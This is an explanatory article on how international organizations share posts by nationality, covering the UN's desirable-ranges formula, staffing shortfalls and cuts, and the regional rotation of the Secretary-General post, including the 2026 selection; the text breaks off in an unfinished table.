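# Rotation, nationality caps and geographic quotas in international organizations

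## What the rules are and how to tell whether they work

International organizations draw their staff, judges and leaders from their member states, which have long argued over how to share the posts. In most organizations, a few dominant states have money, power or expertise that gives them far more influence than an equal share would. At the United Nations (UN), these include the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), each of which can veto the Council's decisions. To limit the influence of dominant states, organizations rotate some posts, cap the number of people of one nationality in a body, or set targets for staff from each country.

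Anyone with a staff list can count nationalities, but the count does not show whether a rule about nationality changed what an organization does in a way that a dominant state did not want, which is much harder to establish.

### The international civil servant

Before 1914, governments staffed the few international offices by lending them officials for a time. The first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the world wars, followed the same model. Dag Hammarskjöld (1961) described this plan, drawn up by the British official Maurice Hankey, in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave as the UN's second Secretary-General. Nine national secretaries, each with a staff from home, would take turns as secretary to the League's Council. The independent international official came later, as an alternative to lent staff and rotating posts.

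The League's founding treaty hardly dealt with the question. It provided for a Secretary-General and whatever staff might be required. As Gram-Skjoldager points out in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*, this left the first Secretary-General, the British diplomat Eric Drummond, more or less free to organize the Secretariat as he liked. Drummond wanted permanent staff who answered to the League alone. In a report of May 1920, Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, set out the principles that no nation or group of nations should have a monopoly of the posts and that officials, once appointed, served only the League. In *The independence of the international civil service, 1919-2019*, John Burley (2019) credits Drummond with the wording of the oath in which UN staff still vow to take no instructions from any government.

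Balfour's two principles are in tension. If officials serve only the organization, the mix of nationalities should matter for fairness and reputation but have little effect on decisions. Governments have mostly behaved as if the mix does affect decisions, which would mean that officials' nationality influences their work.

The UN Charter of 1945 adopted both principles in two articles of *Chapter XV*. Under Article 100, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states undertake not to try to influence them. According to Hammarskjöld, the drafters bound governments as well as officials because the German and Italian fascist governments had put pressure on their nationals at the League. Soon afterwards, at a preparatory conference in London, one delegation proposed requiring each government's consent to the hiring of its own nationals,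 but a large majority voted this down.

Article 100 names no penalty for a government that breaks its promise not to influence UN staff, but it has had some use against a dominant state. In 1952 and 1953, US authorities ran highly publicized investigations into the loyalty of Americans on the UN staff. The Secretary-General agreed to receive information about them but held that dismissing someone on a government's mere suspicion would amount to taking instructions. Hammarskjöld reported that Washington came to accept this principle in its procedures, though he was defending his office against Soviet accusations of bias at the time.

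Article 101(3) of the UN Charter makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the "paramount consideration" in hiring, and requires the UN to pay "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The International Court of Justice held in 1987 that a paramount consideration normally gets more weight than any other but is not the only one, a ruling quoted in *The Secretariat of the United Nations*. The drafting history adds little guidance. Meron (1982), in *Charter Powers of the United Nations' Secretary-General with regard to the Secretariat*, found that the founders put merit first but did not otherwise work out how it should relate to geography. They also never defined "geographical basis" or considered weighting posts by population or budget contributions.

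Member states filled the gap with their own interpretations. The US delegation told a United Nations committee that the UN could not sacrifice competence to get a wider spread of nationalities faster. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, repeatedly insisted in its resolutions that the two aims do not conflict, as the UN Joint Inspection Unit (1981) recorded. The Charter does not entitle any state to a number of staff posts, and all such numbers came later, from resolutions or habit.

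### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | What it does | Example | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Passes a post, seat or vote among members in turn | Elected members of the Security Council serve two years and then step down | Binding law in this case; custom in many others |
| Nationality cap | Limits the number of people of one nationality in a body | No two judges of the International Court of Justice may be nationals of the same state | Binding law |
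| Geographic target | Sets a number or band of staff to aim at for each country | The UN's "desirable ranges" | A formula, which members can revise by resolution |
| Reserved post | Keeps a post for nationals of one state or group of states | A French national heads UN peacekeeping | Custom |
| Secondment | Lends a government's employee to an organization for a fixed time, with a right or duty to return | A foreign ministry lends a diplomat for two years | A contract, under the organization's staff rules |

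Article 23 of the United Nations Charter bars an outgoing elected member of the Security Council from immediate re-election, so the elected seats rotate, while the permanent members keep theirs. A nationality cap can apply to as few as two people. The statute of the UN's refugee agency, as Meron notes, requires the High Commissioner to pick a deputy of another nationality. The desirable ranges are targets for the number of a country's nationals in certain posts of the Secretariat, the UN's central staff. The General Assembly's formula derives them from membership, population and budget contributions. UN staffing reports track appointments from "unrepresented and underrepresented" states, but a state below its range cannot claim a particular job.

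Reserved posts at the UN suggest that custom can hold at least as firmly as binding law. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) links peacekeeping to France, political affairs to the United States, counter-terrorism to Russia and humanitarian affairs to the United Kingdom. The Charter provides for none of this. The practice goes back at least to 1946, when, according to Meron, the first UN Secretary-General accepted an understanding among the five big powers about senior posts for their nationals. A British government answer in Hansard (1969) cited Article 101 as the rule for filling posts, and added that successive Secretaries-General had by custom kept the existing geographical balance at the top. Blue Smoke's campaign briefing *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (2023) counts more than 15 Assembly resolutions since 1980 that call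 for an end to reserved posts, but the custom has continued so far.

Unlike the other four, secondment determines an official's next employer. Participants at the London conference of 1945 doubted that seconded officials could put the international interest first while "dependent upon" their governments for their future. There is some evidence for this worry. In *The Determinants of 'International Men'*, Kim and Gray (2025) found that League and International Labour Organization staff who had once worked for their home governments were more likely to leave when war broke out in 1939.

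### Why governments want their nationals inside

A well-placed official can tell their own government early which report will criticize it, which candidate is ahead, and which proposal has support. Officials also help set the agenda and write the first drafts that delegates debate. Parízek and Stephen, in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*, call staff representation a major avenue of states' informal influence. UN officials interviewed for *Behind closed doors* (2024) described three ways governments try to influence appointments: using their financial contributions as leverage, cultivating social networks, and grooming candidates through particular schools and institutions. The study links these tactics to policy development and access to sensitive information.

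Governments also care about what happens after a vote, because decisions are often vague on paper, which can leave much of the deciding to the people who carry them out. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, in a single paragraph, to give the government of the Congo whatever military help might be necessary, in consultation with that government. The government then split into rival centres, each backed by some UN members. Hammarskjöld recalled that the resolution offered little guidance on which of them to consult, and he repeatedly had to ask the Council to comment on his reading of it.

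States seek positions in international organizations partly for reasons that have little to do with influencing decisions. Uzonyi (2026) describes states that expect an elected Security Council seat to bring prestige, more attention from other governments and economic rewards for cooperation. A state may therefore compete hard for a position that gives it almost no say, so strong competition is weak evidence that a position carries influence.

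### Redistribution and dilution

A rule about nationality can change who holds posts, who has access to information and agendas, and what the organization does. A change in who holds posts is redistribution, whether or not any decision changes. Dilution is a fall in a dominant state's ability to shape what the organization decides or does, and only a change in the organization's conduct against that state's wishes demonstrates it.

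The mix of nationalities on the staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, changed considerably between 2004 and 2015. Parízek and Stephen report that the number of Americans on its professional staff fell from 477 to 366, while the number of Chinese staff rose from 43 to 99. But throughout those years the United States kept more than 15 per cent of the votes, enough to block the Fund's most important decisions. The staff figures alone don't show whether the change affected any loans.

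Access lies between holding posts and having influence. A state that loses a director's post may keep a deputy who sees every draft, or fund the unit that writes them. A state can also gain a dozen posts that handle nothing important. Better access makes influence more likely, and a loss of access is worth recording, but neither proves that a state's influence has changed.

Even a clear change in conduct may have nothing to do with dominance. Roberts (2025), in *Geographic Representation and Information Capacity in International Organizations*, found that forecasts for a member state by the economics department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, became more accurate as more staff came from that state. No dominant state had an obvious reason to want worse forecasts, so this is a gain in competence rather than dilution. It also undercuts the common assumption that recruiting from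 more countries must reduce expertise. More relevant evidence comes from Copelovitch and Rickard (2021), who found in *Partisan technocrats* that the IMF demanded less labour-market liberalization from borrowers when its Managing Director was left of centre. This suggests that it can matter who is in charge, but to count the result as dilution we would also need to know that a dominant member wanted the tougher terms and failed to get them.

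That last requirement is hard to meet in practice. Governments do not always state their wishes, and officials who can guess what a large contributor would object to may never propose it. If a state has no objections on record, it may have lost interest, or it may be getting its way without asking. The most useful cases are those in which a dominant state's position is on record and the organization had a real choice.

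### How to measure influence, and the main trap

A rich country with a large diplomatic service and a generous aid budget tends to have nationals in senior posts and to get decisions it likes. Both would be true even if its nationals did nothing for it. Posts can also affect decisions through money, if a government pays more into an agency once one of its citizens runs it. A correlation between posts and favourable decisions therefore proves very little, and researchers look for comparisons that hold a state's overall influence constant.

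One approach compares the decisions a state receives while its national holds a post with those it receives before and after. The state's size, wealth and history stay roughly the same from one year to the next, so if favourable decisions jump when its national takes over and drop when that person leaves, this suggests the post is the cause. But a state may win the post just as its influence is rising for other reasons, so researchers check whether decisions had already begun to shift in the years before the appointment. If they had, the post is probably not the cause.

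Another compares the years before and after a rule change. Here the danger is that something else changed too, such as the end of the Cold War. The usual remedy is to subtract the change among similar states that the rule did not touch:

effect = (after − before, for affected states) − (after − before, for unaffected states)

Suppose a new cap applies to one group of states, and the share of decisions in their favour falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If the share for comparable states outside the cap falls from 60 to 55 per cent over the same years, the cap accounts for 5 of the 10 points. This estimate assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the cap.

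Temporary seats allow a similar comparison, between the same country with and without a seat. The comparison works best when a fixed calendar assigns the seats, because a state then cannot have used its influence to win one. It is less reliable when seats are filled by election, since states campaign for them. Reserved posts attract the most suspicion but are the hardest to test, because if the same state always holds the post, there is no period without it to compare.

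Researchers can also follow individual officials. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, borrowed a method from research on courts, where some judges are harsher than others and the same judge hears many cases. They collected the career histories of 835 IMF mission chiefs, the officials with primary responsibility for a given country, and coded 15,790 loan conditions from 1980 to 2016. They estimated how demanding each chief was from his or her other countries and found that this predicted the terms for the current one. A chief one standard deviation more demanding than average added about 2.2 conditions to a programme, or 6 per cent.

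The method works only if assignments do not depend on the thing under study. Lang and colleagues found that a country's economic and political situation did not predict the leaning of the chief it received. But Clark finds that the IMF and the World Bank assign staff with privileged characteristics, including nationality, to economically powerful countries. A study that simply compared the results of officials from different countries would therefore also pick up differences between the places they were sent.

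Lang and colleagues expected IMF staff to have the most freedom where powerful members had the least at stake. They treated a borrower's close alliance with the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, as a sign that a loan mattered politically. For those borrowers, the mission chief's ideology no longer had a statistically significant effect. This does not prove that the effect was zero, and the study measured ideology, not nationality. Still, the result is consistent with officials shaping ordinary business and powerful members stepping in when they care. If nationality rules work through the same officials, they could change many routine decisions without changing those a dominant state cares about, so evidence from routine decisions should count for less in judging dilution.

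## The United Nations Secretariat: targets for staff from each country

If an official's nationality matters mostly in routine business, the UN Secretariat is a good place to look for its effects. Its staff write the reports, prepare the budgets and run the field missions that member states debate. Since 1948, the General Assembly has had targets, called desirable ranges, for the number of staff from each country.

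Each member state has a target range for how many of its nationals hold geographical posts in the Secretariat, such as 5 to 22 for Kenya in 2024. These posts are professional and more senior jobs on the regular budget, except language jobs such as translation. A country with nobody in these posts is "unrepresented", one below its range is "underrepresented", and one above it is "overrepresented". The upper end of the range is not a nationality cap. In 2024, nationals of overrepresented countries took 28 of the 104 geographical posts that went to outside recruits, according to the Secretary-General's annual staffing report, *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025).

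### From contributions alone to three factors

The General Assembly's first resolution on recruitment, in 1947, called for hiring widely to avoid "undue predominance of national practices", which comes close to an aim of diluting any one country's influence. But the target ranges set a year later depended only on what each member paid into the regular budget, so the biggest contributors had the biggest targets. Secretary-General António Guterres traced this history in the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018).

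In December 1962, after many newly independent states had joined, the Assembly added two more factors: membership, which counts equally for every state, and population. It changed the weights several times over the next 25 years. In 1986 it asked for calculations that moved towards equal weight for membership and contributions. Resolution 42/220 A, which took effect on 1 January 1988, set the weights at 55 per cent for contributions, 40 per cent for membership and 5 per cent for population. The Assembly has kept those weights since.

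In resolution 77/278, adopted in 2023, the Assembly changed other parts of the system from 1 January 2024. It extended the system to more posts, including regular-budget posts in peacekeeping operations and special political missions (mostly civilian missions that support peace talks and political transitions). It also required every range to be updated annually and the system to be reviewed every five years.

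### The formula, and what it gives the United States

The calculation starts from a midpoint for each state:

midpoint = (0.40 × P ÷ N) + (0.55 × P × c) + (0.05 × P × p)

Here P is the number of geographical posts, N the number of member states, c the state's share of the regular budget and p its share of the members' total population. The states' midpoints add up to P, so a higher midpoint for one state means lower midpoints for others.

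In January 2024 there were 5,102 geographical posts and 193 members. The United States pays 22 per cent of the regular budget and has a little over 4 per cent of the population. Its three parts are:

- membership: 0.40 × 5,102 ÷ 193 = 10.6 posts
- contributions: 0.55 × 5,102 × 0.22 = 617 posts
- population: about 11 posts

The midpoint of the target range for the United States is about 639 staff. The official range, 543 to 734, extends 15 per cent either side of that. About 97 per cent of the American entitlement comes from the country's financial contribution to the UN.

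The formula gives the United States 24 times as many posts as an equal division, under which every country would get 26. Dividing the posts by contributions alone, as was done before 1962, would give it about 1,122. The factors added since then have reduced that number by more than 40 per cent.

For a small state, 15 per cent of the midpoint is only a post or two, so the formula also sets a minimum band. In 1988 the Assembly fixed this at 4.8 posts above and below the midpoint. This was the equal share at the time, 6.8 posts, minus the two posts that the Assembly had earlier set as the smallest lower limit a state could have. The minimum stayed at 4.8 for 36 years, although the numbers used to calculate it changed.

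The minimum of 4.8 posts either side of the midpoint no longer produces the official ranges. Kenya's midpoint is about 13, so that minimum would give it a range of 8 to 18. Repeating the 1988 calculation with the 2024 figures gives 10.6 − 2 = 8.6, and 8.6 posts either side of 13 gives Kenya's actual range of 5 to 22. The ranges for Micronesia (2 to 19), Denmark (18 to 35) and the Netherlands (41 to 58) also span 17 posts, as a minimum of about 8.6 would produce. This minimum now sets the width of the range for every state with a midpoint below about 57.

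### Who is short of staff

The General Assembly's budget advisers, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), obtained and published the positions of the countries that were furthest from their ranges on 31 October 2024 (*Composition of the Secretariat*, 2025).

| Country | Nationals in geographical posts | Desirable range | Distance from range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 152 | 413–558 | 261 short |
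| Japan | 84 | 204–276 | 120 short |
| United States | 435 | 543–734 | 108 short |
| Kenya | 88 | 5–22 | 66 over |
| Italy | 161 | 87–117 | 44 over |
| Spain | 111 | 61–83 | 28 over |

The three largest contributors to the budget, the United States, China and Japan, are all underrepresented. At the end of 2024, the Secretariat needed 654 more staff to bring every country up to its lower limit, and 493 of them, about three in four, would have had to come from these three countries. The 17 countries with nobody in a geographical post needed only 62 more staff between them, almost half of them from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

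The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget but had about 11 per cent of the filled geographical posts. The ranges cannot have diluted the American share, since the number of Americans was below the country's range. A low headcount also does not show that the United States gets less of what it wants. France, another permanent member, had 168 people, above its upper limit of 154, so the ranges had not held its numbers down either.

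The formula also gives emerging powers very different ranges, because under its weights an emerging power raises its range mainly by paying more. Parízek and Stephen argue that emerging powers want more posts in international organizations, and the formula gives China a strong claim to more in the UN Secretariat. China's staff in geographical posts rose from 87 at the end of 2017 to 152 in late 2024, but the lower limit of its range rose much faster, from 169 to 413. India has about as many people as China but pays far less, and its range is 73 to 98, the same as Canada's. Brazil had a range of 75 to 101 in 2017, which has since dropped to 63 to 85 because its share of the budget fell. It was 21 people short in 2017 and is now overrepresented.

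### The improvement of 2024

The number of countries within range changed little between 2019, when it was 108, and 2023, when it was 103. On 1 January 2024 the Assembly added 1,289 posts to the system. By 30 November 2024 the number of countries within range had risen to 122, and the number of underrepresented countries had fallen from 39 to 29.

| | 31 December 2023 | 31 January 2024 | 31 December 2024 |
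|---|---|---|---|
| All geographical posts | 3,813 | 5,102 | 5,127 |
| Held by staff who count towards a range | 3,154 | 3,901 | 3,914 |
| Vacant | 365 | 862 | 906 |

(Staff on temporary or limited appointments, who do not count towards a range, hold the remaining posts.)

The number of staff who counted toward the targets rose by 747 in January and by 13 over the next eleven months. Almost all of the January increase came from people already working for the UN, in jobs that had not previously counted. Meanwhile, external recruitment to geographical posts fell from 176 in 2022 to 128 in 2023 and 104 in 2024.

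Changes to the ranges also helped. For the smallest states, the annual update lowered the bottom of the range from three posts to two and raised the top from 14 to 19. A small country with two nationals in geographical posts therefore moved from underrepresented to within range on 1 January. Guterres had calculated in 2018 that such an update, applied to the staffing figures for the end of 2017, would have raised the number of countries within range from 103 to 116 without any new appointments. His predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, had recommended the update in 2014 and again in 2016, but the Assembly did not act either time.

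Seventeen underrepresented states came within their target range during 2024, all of which had been only one or two people short. Five states stopped being unrepresented. Angola and Belize did so through outside recruitment. Brunei and Guinea-Bissau each had a national who moved from another UN job into a geographical post, and Andorra had one whose existing post in a political mission began to count.

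In 2024 the Secretariat recruited 33 people from outside to geographical posts who came from underrepresented countries, while 55 staff from those countries left such posts. Internal transfers made up some of the difference, but outside recruitment alone would have widened the shortfall.

The shortfall grew for the largest contributors because adding posts raised the lower limits of their target ranges faster than it added their nationals. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, it rose from 26 to 113 officials for the United States, from 171 to 258 for China and from 86 to 122 for Japan. The number of countries within range does not show this, because San Marino, which is two officials short, counts the same as China, which is 258 short.

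The Secretariat has been fairly open about the causes. In the United Nations' *Overview of human resources management reform for the period 2023–2024* (2024), Guterres called progress from 2019 to 2023 slow and wrote that the change in the system had itself improved the figures. A year later he said the main factor was the larger number of posts, and also cited outside recruitment and internal moves. He said recruitment was weak because the UN was short of cash, had partly frozen hiring for regular-budget posts, and could not fill many of the posts it had just added.

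He had two further arguments that the targets were working. The first was that unrepresented and underrepresented countries kept about a third of outside recruitment in 2024 even though their number had fallen from 60 to 48. This is fair, but that third was only 35 of 104 people. The second, which is better evidence, was that the success rate of applicants from underrepresented countries for geographical posts rose from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent between 2020 and 2024, and was higher over the whole period than for any other group. One would expect this if recruiters were taking the ranges into account. The 2024 overview, however, found that candidates from countries within or above their range were more likely to succeed. The newer figures cover only geographical posts, which may explain the difference.

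Reclassification made the count more complete by including staff in political missions, and it made their posts subject to the targets in later recruitment. Nearly a fifth of the outside recruits of 2024 went to parts of the UN that had just come into the system. But the change provides little evidence on whether the Secretariat became better at finding people from countries with few staff.

The Assembly has encouraged the Secretary-General to bring every unrepresented and underrepresented state within its range by 2030. Allowing for retirements, Guterres estimated that this would take 779 more staff by the end of 2029, or about 156 a year. That is more than four times the 35 people the Secretariat recruited externally from these states in 2024, and more than it recruited to geographical posts from all countries that year. The 906 vacancies at the end of 2024 exceeded the shortfall of 654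 people, but the Secretariat lacks the money and candidates to fill them. Of the 175 applications per vacancy, about one came from an unrepresented country.

The Secretariat also loses few staff to resignation, an average of 1.2 per cent in 2023, according to the UN internal auditors' *Audit of implementation of the People Strategy in the Secretariat* (OIOS, 2025). The audit found that the Secretariat still had to finish its new strategy for geographical diversity.

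### What the ranges leave out

The Secretariat had 36,757 staff at the end of 2023, but even after the expansion only about 5,100 posts counted towards the ranges. Many of these posts were vacant, so about one staff member in nine counted at the end of 2024. The rest include most support staff, language staff, and staff on the separate peacekeeping budget. Another 6,979 people worked in posts that depended mainly on voluntary contributions, including junior posts that donors fund for their own nationals. The UN also used consultants, contractors and volunteers equivalent to 10,627 full-time workers.

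These exclusions can leave most of a country's professional and higher-level staff uncounted. At the end of 2017, France had 139 people in geographical posts and another 631 in professional or higher jobs that did not count. For China, the figures were 87 and 266. A government that wanted more of its nationals in the Secretariat could pay for posts outside the ranges without changing its official status. ACABQ asked how many people later move from such posts to ones funded by the regular budget, but the Secretariat does not collect those figures.

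The ranges also count every post equally, so a junior officer counts as much as an under-secretary-general. A country could therefore stay within its range while trading several junior posts for a few senior ones. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to limit influence. In 2005 and 2010, the Secretary-General offered the General Assembly the option of weighting posts by salary, but the Assembly did not adopt it.

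Recruitment across the wider Secretariat looks quite different from what the ranges suggest. Candidates from African states submitted 37.5 per cent of applications for professional, director-level and field service jobs advertised from 2019 to 2023, but made up 24.7 per cent of those selected. Candidates from Western European and other states, a UN group that includes the United States, Canada and Australia, submitted 26.8 per cent of applications and made up 39.8 per cent of those selected. The UN chose about ten candidates for every 1,000 applications from the Western group, and about four for every 1,000 from the African group.

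According to ACABQ's figures, 67 per cent of Western applications and 51 per cent of African ones passed the first screening. At the final stage, the Secretariat selected 34 per cent of recommended Western candidates and 26 per cent of recommended African ones. These candidates had already passed an assessment, so a lack of basic qualifications cannot easily explain the final gap. The gap does not prove bias, because the two groups may apply for different jobs or differ in their experience of UN work. Guterres's 2024 overview attributed some of the slow progress to faults in the selection system, including too much reliance on years of experience and level of education, and an interview method that worked against geographical balance.

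Kenya, Uganda, Ghana and Zimbabwe were all overrepresented under the ranges at the end of 2024, largely because they pay little into the budget and so have low upper limits. But in February 2026 the African Group told the Assembly's Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, that it was deeply concerned about imbalances in posts inside and outside the system, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026). The ranges and the African Group's concern rest on different ideas of a fair share, so both are consistent with the figures.

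### Other weights

The 2018 assessment tested several alternatives using staff numbers from the end of 2017. With updated limits and the existing weights, 116 countries would have been within range. Moving five percentage points of weight from contributions to membership raised this to 119, and moving 15 points raised it to 130. Another option halved the weight of contributions and gave the other half to countries that supply peacekeeping troops and police. That lowered the number to 96, because it set high new targets for countries with few nationals in the Secretariat.

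The same number of staff can put a country within its target range or below it, depending on the weights. For example, with 5,102 posts, moving 15 percentage points of weight from contributions to membership would lower the United States' midpoint from 639 to about 474 and its range to roughly 403–545. The 435 Americans in these posts in October 2024 would then be within range. China, with 152, would still be far below its range.

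Such a change would weaken a large contributor's claim to future posts, so it would come closer to a limit on dominant states than the present formula does. It would not remove anyone from a post or reduce the influence that states gain through money. Members have found it very hard to agree on such a change. The Secretary-General gave the Assembly options for new weights in 1991, and a working group reported in 1993 that it could not agree on conclusions. Further proposals in 2002 and 2005 led to no recorded decision. In 2023 the Assembly accepted more posts and updated limits, which made most countries look better against their targets without reducing the weight given to any country's contribution.

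### After the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The cash shortage then led to a 2026 budget that cut staff posts by almost 19 per cent (IISD, *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*). The UN's financial controller told delegates that the UN would cut 2,900 positions on 1 January 2026 and that more than 1,000 staff departures were already final (Global Issues, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025).

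The latest figures on representation date from just before those posts disappeared. In November 2025, 19 countries were unrepresented and 25 were underrepresented, according to the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that also spoke for China. The bloc called the trend encouraging because the figures for 2020 had been 20 and 37. Since the end of 2024, though, the number of unrepresented countries had risen from 17, while the number of underrepresented ones had fallen from 31.

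In February 2026 ACABQ was still asking the Secretariat how the cuts had affected geographical balance. The staff unions' representative, Narda Cupidore, told the Fifth Committee that the loss of nearly 3,000 posts in a year had strained efforts to improve that balance. Neither ACABQ nor the unions gave a breakdown by nationality, so it is too early to tell which countries lost most.

The official figures, when published, may be a poor guide to this because the ranges shrink with the number of posts. If geographical posts fell by the same 19 per cent, to about 4,150, the American lower limit would fall from 543 to about 442. With the 435 nationals it had in October 2024, the United States would then be almost within range without any new appointments. The smallest countries face a different risk, because their lower limit stays at two posts however far the total falls, and many have only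 one or two nationals to lose. Papua New Guinea became unrepresented in 2024 when one official left.

The African Group wants the Secretariat to present options for a wider system at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. There may be little hiring for such a system to cover. The *HLCM 51st Session Final Report* (2026) from CEB, the board that coordinates UN agencies, reports a projected fall of about 21 per cent in the UN system's revenue between 2024 and 2027.

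## Senior UN posts: regional turns and posts held by permanent members

Two customs have far more effect on who gets the UN's top posts than the desirable ranges, which don't account for seniority. One is that the post of Secretary-General should rotate among the world's regions. The other is that nationals of permanent members always head certain departments. The two are connected because a candidate for Secretary-General needs the permanent members' consent and, once in office, will appoint the heads of departments.

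### How the UN chooses its Secretary-General

Under Article 97 of the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". A recommendation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. In 1946 the Assembly said it would be desirable for the Council to recommend a single candidate, and the Council has never recommended more, so the Assembly's part is largely a formality. The main exception came in 1950, when the Council could not agree on a candidate and the Assembly extended the term of the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie of Norway, by three years on its own authority. Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the Council's work, gives this history in *Power, Process and Participation* (2026).

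Since 1981 the Council has tested candidates in straw polls, which are informal secret ballots. Each member marks each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In some rounds the permanent members use ballots of a different colour, so a candidate can learn that a veto is likely but not who would cast it.

The early stages have become more open. For the 2026 selection, the presidents of the Council and the Assembly invited nominations in a joint letter in November 2025. Only member states can nominate candidates, but a candidate does not have to be nominated by their own country. According to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, candidates must submit a vision statement, a curriculum vitae and details of their campaign funding, and the president of the Assembly then holds webcast question sessions with them.

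The permanent members have kept control of the choice of Secretary-General. When the Assembly negotiated these rules in 2025, other states wanted the Council to recommend several candidates, the Assembly to hold its own straw polls, and the Secretary-General to serve a non-renewable seven-year term. The permanent members opposed all three proposals, and none was adopted. They also resisted a detailed list of qualifications; one diplomat told Security Council Report that "you don't need a job description" if you are going to pick the winner yourself.

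Reappointment affects the whole bargain over senior posts, because a Secretary-General who wants a second term has to keep all five permanent members content throughout the first. Ban Ki-moon of South Korea, who served two terms from 2007 to 2016, told the Council in December 2025 that the present system leaves Secretaries-General "overly dependent" on the permanent members for an extension.

### What a region's turn binds

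The Charter contains nothing about regional turns. The Assembly first mentioned them in 1997, when it endorsed a working group's view that the search for the best candidate should continue to include "due regard" for regional rotation. The Charter uses the same imprecise phrase about geography in hiring. Some Council members think rotation is a principle they should follow. Others don't consider it a principle but will sometimes vote for a wider spread of regions, and a third group thinks only merit should count.

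Western Europeans have had eight terms as Secretary-General, Asians four, Africans three, Latin Americans two and Eastern Europeans none. The nine people who have held the post all came from countries without a permanent seat on the Security Council.

The custom grew out of rival claims. In 1981 African states backed Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania against Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who wanted a third term. After 16 inconclusive rounds of voting, both stepped aside. Nine new candidates came forward, mostly from Latin America, whose states thought it was their turn. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru won. Ten years later the Organisation of African Unity endorsed six Africans. Candidates from Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and the Philippines also stood, but the Council chose Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt.

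The 1996 selection of a Secretary-General shows that a regional turn protects the region's claim to the post but not the incumbent. The United States opposed a second term for Boutros-Ghali, which ended his chances. Other regions then held back from offering candidates, on the understanding that Africa's turn was not over, and Kofi Annan of Ghana got the post. The custom limited the United States only in that the replacement had to come from Africa.

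Regions have an interest in respecting one another's turns because they expect something in return. John Bolton, the US ambassador to the UN in 2006, attributed Asia's turn that year to a 2001 deal in which Asian states agreed to support a second term for Annan and African states agreed to back an Asian after him. All but one of the candidates in 2006 were Asian, including Ban, who won.

In 2016 most governments thought it was Eastern Europe's turn to provide the Secretary-General. The region had never held the post and put up many candidates, but the Council chose António Guterres of Portugal. Interviews afterwards suggested that Council members had cared more about the candidates' qualities than their region. Nobody had settled what happens to a region that is passed over, so it was unclear whether Eastern Europe or Latin America would be next.

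### The 2026 selection

By early 2026 most governments seemed to have settled on Latin America and the Caribbean as the region for the next secretary-general. As late as September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* described a choice from that region as a strong possibility. Some of the best evidence for the custom of regional rotation came from Africa. When Burundi nominated Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, Nigeria protested to the African Union that it was another region's turn. It wrote that breaking the "time-honoured principle of continental rotation" would put the Union's own position in jeopardy "now and in the future". Nigeria was willing to give up Africa's claim to the post this time to protect its claim to the next turn. Sall withdrew in October.

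The United States has been less deferential to rotation. In October a US envoy argued that the next Secretary-General should be chosen on merit rather than by rotation or gender (Massoud, 2026, *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*).

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the first straw poll on 30 July with ten "encourage" votes. She fell to seven in August and recovered to nine in September, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). By 5 November she had 12, as reported in Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026).

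Meanwhile the field had widened. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, entered on 21 October, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), and a former Turkish foreign minister followed. Of the eight candidates in November, five came from Latin America and the Caribbean and three from elsewhere. The tenth poll, on 30 November, gave these results for the four leading candidates:

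| Candidate | Country | Encourage | Discourage | "Discourage" votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett | Guyana | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi | Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) lists Rodrigues Birkett with five "discourage" votes, but The Straits Times' *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (2026) lists her with seven.

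All 15 members took a position on Grynspan, so the totals imply that eight of the ten elected members and three of the five permanent members supported her. The other two permanent members opposed her, which was enough to stop her. Nusseibeh was from outside the region whose turn it was supposed to be. She had cut her opposition among the permanent members from three to one in ten days, but was still one vote short of the nine she needed.

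As of 4 December 2026, the Council had not chosen a successor to Guterres, whose term was due to end on 31 December. ABC News reported that the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats speculated that an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker while the search continued, probably with new candidates. Latin American and Caribbean states were still demanding the post for their region, according to *UNSC deadlocked over next secretary-general despite 40-day deadline* (Louis, 2026).

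It is therefore too early to say whether the region will get its turn. Even if it does, the permanent members will have decided which Latin American or Caribbean candidate was acceptable. Some observers quoted by Security Council Report doubt that the custom could easily survive if the Council passed over the expected region for a second time in a row.

### The departments that permanent members hold

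The Secretary-General appoints the under-secretaries-general who run the UN's departments. Blue Smoke listed the heads of four major departments up to May 2023:

| Department | Nationality of head | Heads |
|---|---|---|
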